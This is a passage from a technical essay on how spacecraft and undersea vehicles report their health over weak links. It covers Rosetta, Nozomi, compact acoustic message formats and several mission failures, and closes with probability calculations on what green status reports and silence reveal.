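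Controllers expected no signal from Rosetta during hibernation, so they could not infer anything about its health from silence. They could not have distinguished better outcomes from worse ones, as a weekly tone would have allowed, or started a rescue early. The decision to hibernate rested entirely on earlier tests and analysis, and required confidence in a sequence that nobody could correct once it had started.

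On January 20, 2014, at 10:00 universal time, the onboard clocks started that sequence. Rosetta warmed its star trackers, stopped its spin, found its orientation and pointed its antenna toward Earth. It transmitted a carrier only after these steps, and the signal took about 45 minutes to arrive. The operators expected it between 17:30 and 18:30 and received it at 18:18.

This carrier had no code for health, but Rosetta could not have sent it from the right direction if its computer, power system, star trackers or attitude control had failed completely. A single signal sent after a long chain of operations can therefore be stronger evidence of health than a tone that the software could send with most equipment off.

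The time of arrival was also informative. The signal came late in its window, and engineers later found in the telemetry that the main computer had restarted unexpectedly during the wake-up. The fault-tolerant design had recovered and continued. A good status tone would have looked the same with or without this restart, and engineers could not have established the cause from the delay alone.

### Nozomi's yes-or-no answers

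Nozomi, Japan's first Mars mission, is unusual because its operators chose the questions. A circuit failed after a solar flare on April 21, 2002. From April 26, the spacecraft sent no telemetry and its heating control did not work, according to the Japanese space agency (JAXA, 2004). The agency's timeline shows that the Usuda ground station picked up Nozomi's radio carrier, but telemetry modulation was still off, so the carrier had no data on it.

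They reportedly turned that carrier into a one-bit status signal. Nozomi's onboard autonomy function could check a condition and carry out a command if the condition was true. An operator could, for example, tell the spacecraft to switch off its carrier if a tank was warmer than 10 degrees. The tank was above that temperature if the carrier disappeared at the expected time, and was not if the carrier continued.

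One bit is very little, but a sequence of questions can narrow the possibilities quickly. Suppose a temperature could have any of 64 values, one degree apart. The first question asks whether it lies in the upper half, which leaves 32 values, and each later question halves the remainder. The number of questions is

log₂ 64 = 6.

If the spacecraft were as far from Earth as the Sun is, each question and answer would take at least 16 minutes and 38 seconds, so all six would take about 100 minutes. Using this method to monitor 76 channels, the number Deep Space 1's summarizer monitored, would take more than five days of uninterrupted contact. The method is practical only when the operators already know which few measurements matter.

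Querying a spacecraft directly, unlike relying on a status tone, does not require engineers to foresee the fault before launch. The spacecraft selects its tone from a list that engineers wrote in advance, and it may keep sending "nominal" during a fault that is not on the list. An operator who doubts a reading can ask about it and base the next question on the answer. Operators then rely much less on the spacecraft's own assessment of what is normal, but they still depend on its sensors and on software that evaluates the condition correctly.

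Silence is also ambiguous here, because a missing carrier could mean "yes" or a failed transmitter. To reduce this risk, the command can include a time for the carrier to return, so that a real answer is a gap of known length. An operator can also ask the opposite question afterward, such as whether the tank is at or below 10 degrees. Exactly one of the two questions should produce a gap. If both or neither do, something other than the temperature is affecting the answer.

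The carrier was itself fragile. In ground tests, engineers short-circuited the outputs of a power supply, which stayed on for only 1.6 to 4.4 milliseconds, according to JAXA (2004). They also tested three relays, energizing each one's "on" and "off" coils at the same time about 400 times. Sometimes a relay came to rest touching neither contact, and occasionally one changed state. Behavior varied greatly between relays. From these results the engineers developed an operation to restore Nozomi's beacon with the help of the autonomy function, which had also made the one-bit answers possible.

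Navigators also needed the radio signal to find the spacecraft's orbit. Yamakawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2003) rank doing this without telemetry among the most difficult tasks of the mission. For most of the period without telemetry, the high-gain antenna did not point toward Earth. The work still gave the navigators useful experience in orbit determination, because a carrier provides evidence about a spacecraft's motion even when it carries no data.

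The one-bit answers helped the operators understand the damaged spacecraft, but a status signal could not repair it. JAXA said the mission could succeed at Mars only if the heating circuit recovered, so that the main engine could reach its working temperature, and telemetry returned, so that the instruments' data could reach Earth. Nozomi arrived near Mars at the end of 2003 but did not enter orbit.

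### A standard service and a standard for short links

The Deep Space Network's 2015 services catalog includes a Beacon Tone Service among its standard telemetry services. Standard services generally require the network only to adapt tables and settings for each mission and test the connection. This removes one of the obstacles that the Deep Space 1 team faced, since its engineers had to bring their own detector to a research antenna.

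According to the same catalog, the slowest ordinary telemetry that the network supports is 10 bits per second, and at least 40 is recommended so that the receiver can lock on quickly. A spacecraft whose signal is too weak for that may still be able to send a tone. But the ground equipment can also cause missed tones. The catalog gives the normal availability of telemetry services as 95%, or 98% for critical events. If a weekly tone did no better than 95%, the ground equipment alone would cause two or three missed tones a year.

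Proximity-1 is an international protocol for short radio links, such as the one between a Mars rover and an orbiter overhead. It is described in *Proximity-1 Space Link Protocol* (2003), a draft from CCSDS, the committee in which space agencies agree on data formats. Either craft can start a session by hailing the other. The hailing craft first sends only a carrier, then a fixed pattern of filler bits that lets the receiver synchronize, and finally the message. Unlike a status tone, the carrier announces a transmission but doesn't indicate the craft's health.

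The craft are close together, so signals are stronger and delays are short. The slowest rate is 1,000 bits per second, a hundred times the minimum for deep-space telemetry. An orbiter that hails a rover can therefore collect measurements and has little need for a coarse status. ISO adopted this radio layer as *Space data and information transfer systems* (2015) and confirmed it in a review that ended in February 2026. The standard helps craft from two agencies make contact, but each mission still decides which faults should raise an alarm.

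### Why undersea links are slow and lossy

Operators of undersea vehicles face some of the same problems at distances of a few kilometers. Seawater absorbs most radio waves within meters, so a submerged vehicle communicates by sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 meters per second, so a message from 5 kilometers away takes 3.3 seconds to arrive. In that time, a radio signal in space travels a million kilometers, more than twice the distance to the Moon.

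Sound also limits the data rate, because water absorbs high frequencies much more strongly than low ones. The loss is roughly 1 decibel per kilometer at 10 kHz but more than 30 at 100 kHz, so a link over several kilometers has to use low frequencies, which offer little bandwidth.

Echoes limit the data rate further. Suppose a vehicle and its ship's receiver are both 50 meters below the surface and 1 kilometer apart. Sound that bounces off the surface travels about 5 meters farther than the direct sound and arrives 3.3 milliseconds later. At 5,000 bits per second, each bit lasts 0.2 milliseconds, so its echo overlaps the bit sent about 17 places later. At 80 bits per second, a bit lasts 12.5 milliseconds, and most of the echo falls within the same bit. Acoustic modems can send data faster by calculating and removing the echoes, but waves and the vehicle's movement keep changing them.

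Movement also shifts the frequency, by about 0.13% for a vehicle traveling at 2 meters per second. That is more than 700 times the relative shift from Juno's entire engine burn, because sound travels much more slowly than radio waves. Noise from ships and breaking waves adds more errors. Some messages never arrive, and an operator who treated every missing one as an emergency would often recall healthy vehicles.

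### A status message of 109 bits

A text report would waste this limited capacity. Engineers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution developed the Compact Control Language, which fits a message into 32 bytes. Its status message combines fault codes with measurements such as position, depth and battery charge. At 80 bits per second, a 32-byte (256-bit) message takes at least 3.2 seconds to send.

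A later format, the Dynamic Compact Control Language, lets engineers state the range and precision of each quantity and calculates the smallest field that can hold it. If a quantity runs from a minimum to a maximum in equal steps, the number of possible values is

N = (maximum − minimum) / step + 1,

and the field needs log₂ N bits, rounded up to a whole number. The following example applies this rule to a vehicle working within 10 kilometers of a known reference point:

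| Field | Range and step | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message type | 0 to 255 | 256 | 8 |
| Vehicle number | 0 to 31 | 32 | 5 |
| Time of day | 10-second steps | 8,640 | 14 |
| Distance east | −10,000 to 10,000 m, 1 m steps | 20,001 | 15 |
| Distance north | −10,000 to 10,000 m, 1 m steps | 20,001 | 15 |
| Depth | 0 to 1,000 m, 1 m steps | 1,001 | 10 |
| Heading | 0 to 358 degrees, 2-degree steps | 180 | 8 |
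| Speed | 0 to 3 m/s, 0.1 m/s steps | 31 | 5 |
| Battery charge | 0 to 100%, 1% steps | 101 | 7 |
| Mission step | 0 to 63 | 64 | 6 |
| Faults | 16 yes-or-no flags | 65,536 | 16 |
| Total | | | 109 |

If the battery is at 57%, its field is binary 0111001. A position 2,350 meters east of the reference point is 12,350 steps above the minimum, so its field is 011000000111110. The whole message fits in 14 bytes with three bits to spare, and a 32-byte frame can hold two messages. At 80 bits per second, one message takes 1.4 seconds to send, not counting what the modem adds for synchronization and error checking.

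The format determines what the operators can find out. Reporting position to 10 centimeters instead of 1 meter would add only six bits. But if the vehicle drifts 12 kilometers from the reference point, the position fields cannot represent its location. Engineers have to decide whether the software should then send the nearest permitted value, which would be misleading, or mark the fields as invalid.

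The fault field involves a similar choice. Sixteen one-bit flags can report any combination of sixteen faults. A five-bit code for the most serious fault, with one value reserved for "no fault", would save 11 bits, but it would report only the leak if a vehicle had both a leak and a failing motor. Neither version can report a fault that engineers left off the list, and status tones have the same limit.

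These messages give operators more information than a tone does. If the charge has fallen from 57% to 41% in an hour, an operator can recognize the problem even if the vehicle's fault checks have left all sixteen flags clear. If the ship and the vehicle have synchronized clocks, the sound's travel time also gives the distance between them, and a timing error of 1 millisecond changes the result by only 1.5 meters. Operators can use this distance as an independent check on whether the vehicle is as far away as its reported position implies.

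### What the vehicle sends first

Usually only one vehicle can transmit at a time without interfering with the others. In some systems a ship asks each vehicle for a report in turn, and in others each vehicle has its own time slot. When its turn comes, the vehicle must choose which waiting message to send. A fixed order, with faults first and science last, is simple, but a steady stream of status messages could keep the science data from ever being sent.

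Goby, an open-source software package for undersea communication, avoids this by letting the priority of a message type grow while it waits:

P = V × (time since this type was last sent) / L,

where V is the value that engineers assign to the type and L the time for which such a message stays useful. Suppose status messages have a value of 100 and a lifetime of 60 seconds, while science samples have a value of 10 and a lifetime of 600 seconds. If the vehicle sends a status message every 30 seconds, the status priority reaches 50 each time. A science sample reaches 50 after waiting 3,000 seconds, so one gets through about every 50 minutes. A fault message with a value of 1,000 would overtake both within seconds.

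People choose these numbers in advance, but the vehicle's software assigns each new observation to a type. If it classifies an odd motor current as routine, the reading waits with the other routine data or expires before it is sent. Deep Space 1's summaries have a similar weakness, because in both cases the onboard software controls the alarm and the evidence that might contradict it. A mission can reserve an occasional slot for readings that the software did not select, though this leaves less capacity for other data.

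An underwater vehicle has to surface before it can send most of its data. A gigabyte of sonar data would take more than three years to send at 80 bits per second, and 18 days even at 5,000. Once at the surface, the vehicle can use satellite navigation to correct its position and send a short report by satellite. Operators usually copy the full logs when the vehicle is back on deck or within range of a faster radio link. Surfacing at an agreed time also serves as a heartbeat, and the satellite position shows how far the vehicle's own navigation had drifted.

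A vehicle under ice can't surface on request. In 2022 the University of Gothenburg's vehicle Ran traveled more than 1,000 kilometers over 27 days beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf in Antarctica, reaching 17 kilometers into the cavity and mapping the underside of the ice in detail. Its operators had no contact with it when it was far under the ice, so its return to the agreed meeting point was the main sign that a dive had gone well. In January 2024 it failed to return from another dive. As with Rosetta, the operators couldn't tell whether silence was a sign of trouble until the vehicle was due back.

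| Scheme | Who starts the exchange | What the signal can convey | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRTF alarm tone (proposal) | The telescope, only after detecting a fault | "Help" | Good health or an inability to transmit, until the next 12-hour pass |
| Parker Solar Probe | The probe, after each solar pass | One of four levels of health | Nothing during the planned gap; a possible fault once the tone is due |
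| Mars landings and Juno's burn | The spacecraft, as events occur | Completed steps and faults; up to 8 bits per tone on the Mars rovers | A failure, or an antenna facing the wrong way |
| Rosetta in hibernation | The spacecraft, when its clocks end hibernation | A carrier, whose arrival shows that the main systems work | Nothing for 31 months; a possible failure after the expected window |
| Nozomi after its failure | The operators, with a question | "Yes" or "no" | The chosen answer, or a failed transmitter |
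| Undersea status message | The ship's request or the vehicle's time slot | Measurements and fault flags in a few dozen bytes | Often a lost message; a possible fault after several misses or a missed surfacing |

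## Failures and scares in which the vehicle's own report was wrong or missing

The good tones from New Horizons and Parker Solar Probe came from spacecraft that turned out to be working. Accidents on other missions show how reliable a health report is when something serious goes wrong. Seven accidents between 1998 and 2025 left enough public evidence to compare the spacecraft's own report with what engineers later found.

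These cases can't show how often a favorable report is wrong, because agencies investigate spacecraft that fail, not uneventful periods when the software was right. In several cases investigators could name only a probable cause. The published accounts also don't indicate that any of the seven spacecraft was using a status tone at the time, so we can only speculate about whether one would have helped.

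### Voyager 1's impossible readings

In May 2022 JPL announced that the readings from Voyager 1's attitude control system no longer made sense. Some looked random, and others described states the system could not be in. This system keeps the main antenna pointed at Earth, so a real failure could have cut off contact. But the spacecraft was still carrying out commands and returning science data. Its fault protection had not reacted and its signal had not weakened, according to JPL's *Engineers Investigating NASA’s Voyager 1 Telemetry Data* (2022).

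The steady signal was good evidence about the antenna because it did not depend on the suspect readings. A dish concentrates its signal in a beam whose width in degrees is roughly

70 × λ / D,

where λ is the wavelength and D the diameter of the dish. Voyager 1's dish is 3.7 meters across and transmits at a wavelength of about 3.6 centimeters, which gives a beam about 0.7 degrees wide. If the antenna had drifted a third of a degree away from Earth, the signal would have lost about half its power.

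This check can't detect every attitude fault. A spacecraft that rolls around the line to Earth keeps its antenna pointed at Earth, so its signal stays just as strong. The science data and successful commands made a wider failure unlikely.

By the end of August, engineers had found that the attitude control system was sending its data through an onboard computer that had stopped working years earlier and was corrupting the data. They fixed the readings by commanding the system to use the right computer, as JPL's *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA's Voyager 1* (2022) explains. At that point JPL suspected that another computer had issued a faulty command.

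The diagnosis had changed by October 2023. According to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager Team Focuses on Software Patch, Thrusters*, the attitude control system had entered an incorrect mode and was writing commands into memory instead of carrying them out. One of those missed commands had garbled the status reports. The team never learned why, so it prepared a software patch in case the problem recurred. Voyager 1 was therefore less healthy in 2022 than it had seemed, although its antenna was pointed correctly.

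A status tone would very probably have stayed at nominal, because no onboard check had tripped. That would have correctly indicated that the problem was not urgent. But the garbled readings were the visible symptom of a real software fault, and operators who relied on the tone would not have received them. They might have learned of the fault only when it blocked a more important command.

### The gyroscope on STEREO-B

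NASA launched the two STEREO spacecraft in 2006 to watch the Sun from positions ahead of the Earth and behind it. In early 2015 STEREO-B, the trailing spacecraft, was due to pass on the far side of the Sun and lose contact for about 60 days. A command-loss timer restarted the spacecraft if no command arrived for 72.3 hours. Commands thus served as a heartbeat from the ground to the spacecraft, and their absence as a warning. During the passage the timer would have fired about 20 times, and nobody could have seen the result.

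According to a NASA presentation (2015), the original design did not allow for such a long silence, so engineers felt they had to test the new settings beforehand. The hardware was also aging, and each spacecraft had only one usable inertial measurement unit, which senses rotation with gyroscopes. The test succeeded on STEREO-A in July 2014. SpaceRef reports that engineers began the same test on STEREO-B on September 27.

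The timer restarted the spacecraft on October 1 as planned, but its signal came back weak and soon faded. A May 2016 status report (NASA, 2016) describes the few pieces of data engineers extracted from the signal. Three frames from just before the restart showed the spacecraft operating normally, with the inertial unit off and the star tracker supplying its orientation. Three packets from after the restart showed that one of the inertial unit's gyroscopes had failed.

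A dead gyroscope would have been easier to handle. This one apparently kept producing false readings, which the inertial unit marked as good. A simplified case shows the danger. Suppose a gyroscope adds a constant error to the true rotation rate:

measured rate = true rate + error.

Control software that is trying to hold the spacecraft still will adjust it until the measured rate is zero, which leaves

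true rate = −error.

If the error in the measured rotation rate is 2 degrees per second, the software will make a motionless spacecraft turn at 2 degrees per second in the other direction. The readings will then show no rotation. An alarm limit on the measured rate can't catch this fault, so a health report based on that rate would show no problem while the spacecraft was spinning.

In July 2016, NASA strongly suspected that false gyroscope data had caused STEREO-B to begin rotating, but had not confirmed it (NASA, 2016). The star tracker had also failed to supply an orientation after the restart. Engineers had not designed the fault protection to handle simultaneous failures because there were too many possible combinations. For example, 100 single faults can form 4,950 pairs.

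The three packets contained only data on the guidance fault and no summary of the spacecraft. Engineers therefore did not know the state of the radio or the fault protection, according to an earlier NASA status report (2016). An overview like the one that opened Deep Space 1's summaries would have been useful, even if it meant sending less detail about the gyroscope.

Still, the team was able to identify a possible remedy from the packets. NASA (2014) reports that the team requested three hours on a 70-meter antenna every 21 hours and sent commands to keep the failed unit disabled. They heard nothing for almost two years. According to SpaceNews, the Deep Space Network picked up the spacecraft's carrier signal on August 21, 2016. NASA lost contact again about a month later and ended the search in 2018.

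A status tone would have added little during the test, because staff were already watching and could see the signal fade. It could have misled them if the software had chosen the tone from readings marked as good. The decision to supervise the test mattered more, because if the gyroscope had failed during one of the 20 unobserved restarts, engineers would probably have had no packets, and their only evidence would have been the spacecraft's failure to reappear in March.

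### Mars Global Surveyor's last transmission

Mars Global Surveyor had operated for ten years, longer than any other Mars spacecraft up to then, according to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), an internal review board's preliminary report. On November 2, 2006, telemetry showed that one of its solar panels was not turning as commanded. The signal disappeared on the next orbit, according to JPL's *Panel Will Study Mars Global Surveyor Events*.

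The last transmission was accurate but incomplete. It contained a series of alarms and an indication that the spacecraft had stabilized. The trouble with the panel was only the first sign of a problem that began five months earlier, when the team sent a routine memory update to the wrong address. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) explains that the update corrupted positioning parameters, which later put the spacecraft into an attitude that fatally overheated a battery.

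The board reconstructed the probable sequence. One corrupted setting let the panel push against its mechanical stop, which triggered safe mode. The spacecraft then turned so that one of its two batteries was in direct sunlight. The power software mistook the battery's high temperature for a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it, and the other battery could not carry the load alone. Another corrupted setting pointed the antenna in the wrong direction, so the spacecraft could send no further reports. It had probably run out of battery power and lost control of its orientation within 11 hours, according to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*.

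The software's check for battery temperature worked, but the software had no check on whether the safe-mode attitude was itself thermally safe. A fault list that includes "battery too hot" can still lead to the wrong response if its designers considered only one cause.

Sending a tone through the same misdirected antenna would have changed nothing. Through a small antenna with wide coverage, an urgent tone might have reached Earth, but somebody would have had to be listening in time. If operators listened briefly once a day, the chance of a session falling within those 11 hours would have been

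11 / 24 ≈ 46%.

With one session a week, it would have been under 7%. The tone also could not have shown that sunlight was heating the battery, so operators would have had to guess which command to send.

Ordinary telemetry gave no warning in the five months before the accident either, because the corrupted settings had no effect on temperatures or voltages until the spacecraft used them. To find the error, engineers would have had to read back the stored settings and compare them with what they had meant to send. Repeated audits of the measured channels alone would miss this kind of fault.

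### Missing records from Mars Polar Lander and NEAR

Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere on December 3, 1999, and nobody heard from it again. The operators began to suspect a failure when the first signal from the surface did not arrive. Because the lander could not send telemetry during the descent, they had no data on anything that happened after entry began.

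JPL's review board had to rely on designs and ground tests. In the tests, the sensors that detect touchdown could produce a brief false signal when the landing legs unfolded, high above the ground. The flight software could store that signal and act on it once the touchdown check became active, at an altitude of about 40 meters. The board concluded that the software had most probably shut off the engines at that point. The lander would have been descending at about 13 meters per second, and Martian gravity adds 3.7 meters per second every second. It would have hit the ground at

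√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 meters per second,

about nine times the intended speed.

If the board was right, any status report at that moment would have been false, because the software had registered a landing while the vehicle was still in the air. The fall would have taken about 2.3 seconds, less than a quarter as long as one coded landing tone on the later Mars rovers. Investigators could have used such tones to learn whether the parachute opened and the heat shield came off, and so to focus on the last seconds, but the tones could hardly have reported the engine shutdown itself.

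A continuous carrier might have revealed the engine shutdown. In 2.3 seconds of free fall, the lander's speed would have increased by almost 9 meters per second, shifting an 8.4 GHz signal by up to 240 Hz, depending on the direction to Earth. With the engines running, the lander would have slowed down and the frequency would have shifted the other way. Investigators could have distinguished the two cases in a good recording, whatever the touchdown sensors indicated.

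The two Deep Space 2 probes, which traveled with the lander and were meant to strike the surface separately, also sent nothing. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* lists possible causes that include a bounce on impact, a battery failure, a failed radio link and a landing on one side that interfered with the antenna. Some begin with the lander, such as a failure to separate from the cruise stage. Without data from the descent, it was hard to tell even whether the lander and the probes had failed for the same reason.

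The board considered leaving out descent telemetry defensible for a project short of money, but indefensible for the Mars program as a whole. Telemetry could not have saved this lander, since no command would have reached it in time, but it would have helped the designers of the next one.

NEAR, an APL spacecraft bound for the asteroid Eros, lost the data it had recorded during an emergency. On December 20, 1998, it started the engine burn meant to bring it alongside Eros. The software stopped the burn almost immediately because a sideways acceleration had exceeded a limit. Within a minute the spacecraft began to turn abnormally, and the operators lost contact for 27 hours. When NEAR's signal returned, it was stable and in safe mode, but it had fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel.

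While NEAR was turning, its solar panels received too little sunlight. The voltage fell until the spacecraft switched off its data recorder, erasing the recorder's contents. A review board found that the engine's normal start-up had exceeded a limit that was set too low, and that a command was missing from the script for aborted burns. The board could not fully explain the hours of thruster firings that followed. New Horizons's engineers had live telemetry after the safe mode of July 2015 and were able to announce a cause within two days.

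The operators knew at once that NEAR was in trouble, so a tone would not have alerted them sooner. But if the spacecraft had sent tones through small antennas during the 27 hours, some might have reached Earth between turns. A list of tones and their times would have recorded very little, though it would have been on the ground, where a power failure on the spacecraft could not erase it.

### Kepler's emergency between contacts

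With Kepler, NASA's planet-hunting telescope, the main problem was that engineers learned of an emergency late. The telescope was healthy at its regular contact on April 4, 2016. At the next one, on April 7, engineers found it in emergency mode, its lowest operating state, which used a lot of fuel. In a statement on April 8, NASA estimated that the emergency had begun about 36 hours earlier, so engineers found it at most a day and a half after it began.

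A daily tone from Kepler would have alerted the engineers within 24 hours of the start of the problem, which might have saved some fuel and let them request extra antenna time earlier. They would still have needed telemetry, because they used the spacecraft's stored event history to investigate. They stabilized Kepler by April 10, and it resumed its observations on April 22.

NASA later reported that a brief event seemed to have set off a barrage of false alarms, which overwhelmed the system and put the telescope into emergency mode. An urgent tone would therefore have correctly indicated the emergency mode and the need for contact, even though many of the alarms behind it were false. Operators who took the tone as proof of broken hardware would have been wrong.

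### What MAVEN's radio signal revealed

MAVEN, a NASA orbiter that studied the Martian atmosphere, failed during a much shorter gap in contact. On December 6, 2025, it passed behind Mars for what should have been less than an hour. The Deep Space Network did not detect a signal when the orbiter emerged.

NASA has since said that telemetry from before the passage showed all subsystems working normally, but that reading may have been two days old. In its first detailed update, NASA (2025) wrote that it had received no telemetry since December 4, and Scientific American gives the same date for the last detailed information. It is unclear from these accounts whether anything changed between that reading and the passage.

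Engineers later learned more because the network had been recording MAVEN's signal for a study of the atmosphere. The network's open-loop receivers store a band of radio frequencies without first locking onto a carrier, so engineers can search the recording afterward. By mid-December, a fragment of tracking data had suggested that the spacecraft was rotating unexpectedly and that its orbit might have changed.

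Navigators can tell rotation from a change of orbit by the pattern of the frequency shift. A different orbital speed moves the frequency away from the prediction, while rotation makes it swing back and forth as the antenna moves toward Earth and away again. Engineers eventually measured 2.7 revolutions per minute, or one turn every 22 seconds. An antenna 1 meter from the axis would then move at

2π × 1 / 22 ≈ 0.28 meters per second,

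which at 8.4 GHz would swing the frequency by up to about 8 Hz in each direction.

The recordings also contained fragments of telemetry, which showed that MAVEN was in safe mode and rotating unusually fast, as NASA announced in June 2026 when it ended the mission. Astronomy's *NASA fails to reestablish contact, decommissions MAVEN* (2026) describes the recording as a lucky break. MAVEN's project manager, Mike Moreau, told Ars Technica that the onboard measurement of the rotation agreed with the shift in the radio frequency, according to a copy of the article on SoylentNews (2026). That agreement makes the rotation far more certain than either measurement alone could, because a failed gyroscope, like the one on STEREO-B, can change the frequency received on Earth only by making the spacecraft actually turn.

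The review board concluded that the rotation had drained the batteries, probably within hours. It had not explained what started the rotation. Exame's *Nasa depende de sondas de até 25 anos para explorar Marte* (2026), published in late October, reported that the cause was still not public and that NASA expected to release a report by the end of the year.

With a tone linked to safe mode, operators might have learned on December 6 that MAVEN was still transmitting and needed help. The tone would have been hard to detect, because the swing calculated above would have changed its frequency by up to 2.2 Hz per second, enough to smear it in a detector like Deep Space 1's. Correcting for a steady drift would not have removed a back-and-forth swing. A reply from Earth would have taken at least 18 minutes to arrive, leaving time for several commands before the batteries ran down. But Moreau thought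 MAVEN probably could not have recovered from such a fast rotation, so an earlier warning would most likely have improved the diagnosis without saving the spacecraft.

### Losses of time, diagnosis and doubt

Operators can lose time when they learn of a fault late. They can lose the ability to diagnose it when the data never arrive. They can also lose the ability to doubt the vehicle's account, because they have nothing to compare it with. The cases differ in which loss did the most harm:

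| Spacecraft | Delay before operators knew of trouble | Data for a diagnosis | Check on the spacecraft's own account | Probable effect of a status tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | Not published | Full telemetry | Signal strength, science data | Right about urgency, but hid the fault |
| STEREO-B | Short; staff were watching | Three frames and three packets | Fading signal | Little, and possibly misleading |
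| Mars Global Surveyor | One orbit, about two hours | Last telemetry and command records | None after the signal disappeared | None without a second antenna |
| Mars Polar Lander | Until the first signal was due | Designs and ground tests | None | A narrower search; possibly a false "landed" |
| NEAR | Almost none | Little, because the recorder lost its data | None during the 27 hours | A partial timeline |
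| Kepler | Up to 36 hours | Stored event history | Later telemetry | Earlier notice |
| MAVEN | Less than an hour | Fragments in a recording | Frequency shift | Possibly a better diagnosis |

Kepler is the only case in which the operators clearly needed faster notice, which is what a tone provides best. This does not show that tones are rarely useful, because most of the other spacecraft failed during frequent contact or while staff were waiting for a signal, so the failures were noticed quickly. If Mars Global Surveyor's team had already cut its contacts to one a week, it might have taken days to notice the missing signal.

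Poor diagnostic data hampered more of the investigations, and a tone can't help much with that. A tone that signals one of four messages conveys at most two bits, which is too little to distinguish a stuck panel from an overheating battery. The STEREO-B and MAVEN teams made progress with tiny amounts of raw data recovered from the radio signal. A mission that relies on tones could therefore have the ground station record the signal at every session, whatever the detector finds. It could also keep a short event log in memory that, unlike NEAR's recorder, survives a loss of power.

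Operators can easily fail to notice when a report leaves out uncertainty, because a false good report looks exactly like a true one. To check a report, they need a measurement that the suspected fault can't distort. Voyager 1's engineers could use its signal strength, and the Deep Space 1 staff found their clock error by timing the tones on Earth. But each measurement checks only part of the vehicle's report. Voyager 1's strong signal did not reveal that its attitude control system was storing commands instead of carrying them out. Similarly, a perfect carrier signal from Mars Global Surveyor in October 2006 would not have revealed the settings that destroyed it a month later.

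## What theory says a coarse self-report can and cannot tell

Accident investigations don't establish how often a report that all is well is wrong, but probability theory can show what that rate depends on. In the simplest case, software accurately reports what its checks find, sending "nominal" whenever they find nothing, but the checks can't recognize every fault.

### Bits and decisions

A tone chosen from four carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and one chosen from seven, as on New Horizons, at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits. Deep Space 1's summarizer could read 76 channels once a second. At eight bits per reading, an hour of those data comes to

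76 × 8 × 3,600 ≈ 2.2 million bits.

A report is valuable for a decision only if some version of it would change what the operators do. An hour of steady temperatures can leave their plans unchanged, while one red tone can make them book a large antenna. The tone carries very few bits, but bits measure only how many different messages a signal can distinguish, not whether those messages matter to a decision.

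### One green report

Suppose that a new fault appears in 2% of weeks, that the onboard checks cover 80% of faults, and that they raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy weeks. These figures are only an illustration, since no mission has published its own. In 10,000 such weeks the operators would receive:

| | Green report | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault that week | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| No fault | 9,702 | 98 | 9,800 |
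| Total | 9,742 | 258 | 10,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault once the report is in. It divides the green reports that hide a fault by all the green reports:

(0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.41%.

One green report lowers the chance of a fault that week from 2% to about 0.4%. An alarm raises it to 62% (160 out of 258), so more than a third of alarms would be false even though the checks rarely misfire.

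The same figures show when the tone is worth having. An extra eight-hour pass for Deep Space 1 cost about $4,900. Suppose that such a pass always finds the fault in time, and that leaving the fault for another week would cost $500,000. Without a tone, the operators should book a pass every week, because with a 2% chance of a fault, the expected loss from skipping it is $10,000. With the tone, they would book a pass only after an alarm. Those passes would cost an average of $126 a week and missed faults another $2,000, so the tone would save about $2,770 a week.

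With these figures, the tone is useful only if the fault would cost between about $7,900 and $1.2 million, because otherwise it can't affect the decision. For a smaller loss, even an alarm doesn't justify a pass. If the fault would cost $2 million, the expected loss is about $8,200 even after a green report, so the operators should book the pass whatever they hear.

### Forty-six green reports with one blind spot

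A long run of good reports would make a hidden fault very unlikely only if each report were an independent chance to catch the same fault. A fault would then have a one-in-five chance of escaping the first report, one in 25 of escaping the first two, and so on. After 46 green weeks, the chance that the spacecraft had a fault would be only about 0.5%.

But a check that can't recognize a fault this week won't recognize it next week either. If such faults neither repair themselves nor grow into something the checks can detect, they accumulate. Each green week carries a 0.41% chance that a new one has appeared, so after 46 weeks, the length of New Horizons's latest hibernation, the chance that there is at least one is

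1 − (1 − 0.0041)⁴⁶ ≈ 17%.

The chance of a hidden fault depends heavily on the coverage, which operators seldom know. It would be about 5% at 95% coverage and 38% at 50% coverage.

A run of green reports can make the wrong coverage figure look more likely. With the fault rate fixed at 2%, software with 95% coverage would send 46 green reports in a row 26% of the time. Software with 50% coverage would do so 40% of the time, because it misses more faults. Operators who at first thought the two equally likely should therefore end the quiet year 60% confident that they have the worse software. In practice they don't know the fault rate either, so, as with New Horizons, they can't tell from the reports alone whether the spacecraft is reliable or the checks are poor.

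An audit can, because engineers look at data that the checks passed over. Suppose an audit after the 46th week would find 90% of the faults outside the checks' coverage, and it finds none. The chance of a hidden fault falls from 17% to

(0.17 × 0.10) / (0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83) ≈ 2%.

Another green report would have raised it slightly. If engineers did such an audit every four weeks, the chance would stay below 2%.

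This assumes that each audit has an independent 10% chance of missing a fault. An audit can also have a blind spot, such as equipment that is switched off or the stored settings that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor. If it always misses the same tenth of these faults, that tenth alone would account for a risk of about 2% after 46 weeks, and more audits of the same kind would not reduce it.

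### What silence is worth when the transmitter can fail

The calculations so far assume that a report always arrives. Suppose instead that one fault in ten, or one every 500 weeks on average, stops the spacecraft from transmitting.

With an alarm-only signal, a single silent week is still reassuring because the chance that the transmitter has died is only 0.2%. But that risk accumulates, as the hidden faults do, and reaches about 9% after 46 silent weeks. SIRTF's planned 12-hour telemetry passes would have kept it from building up.

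With a heartbeat, the first missing tone is only weak evidence of a dead transmitter. If the ground equipment fails to pick up 5% of tones, ground problems cause most missing tones, and the chance that the transmitter has failed is about 4%. If the operators listen again the next day and hear nothing, that chance rises to 44%, and after a third silent day to 94%. These figures assume that ground problems on different days are unrelated, which would not hold if a wrong frequency prediction persisted all week.

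The harm from a lost message depends on the reporting scheme. When a spacecraft sends regular heartbeats, losing one makes the operators spend some time worrying about a healthy spacecraft, but when it sends only alarms, losing one leaves them believing that a faulty spacecraft is healthy.

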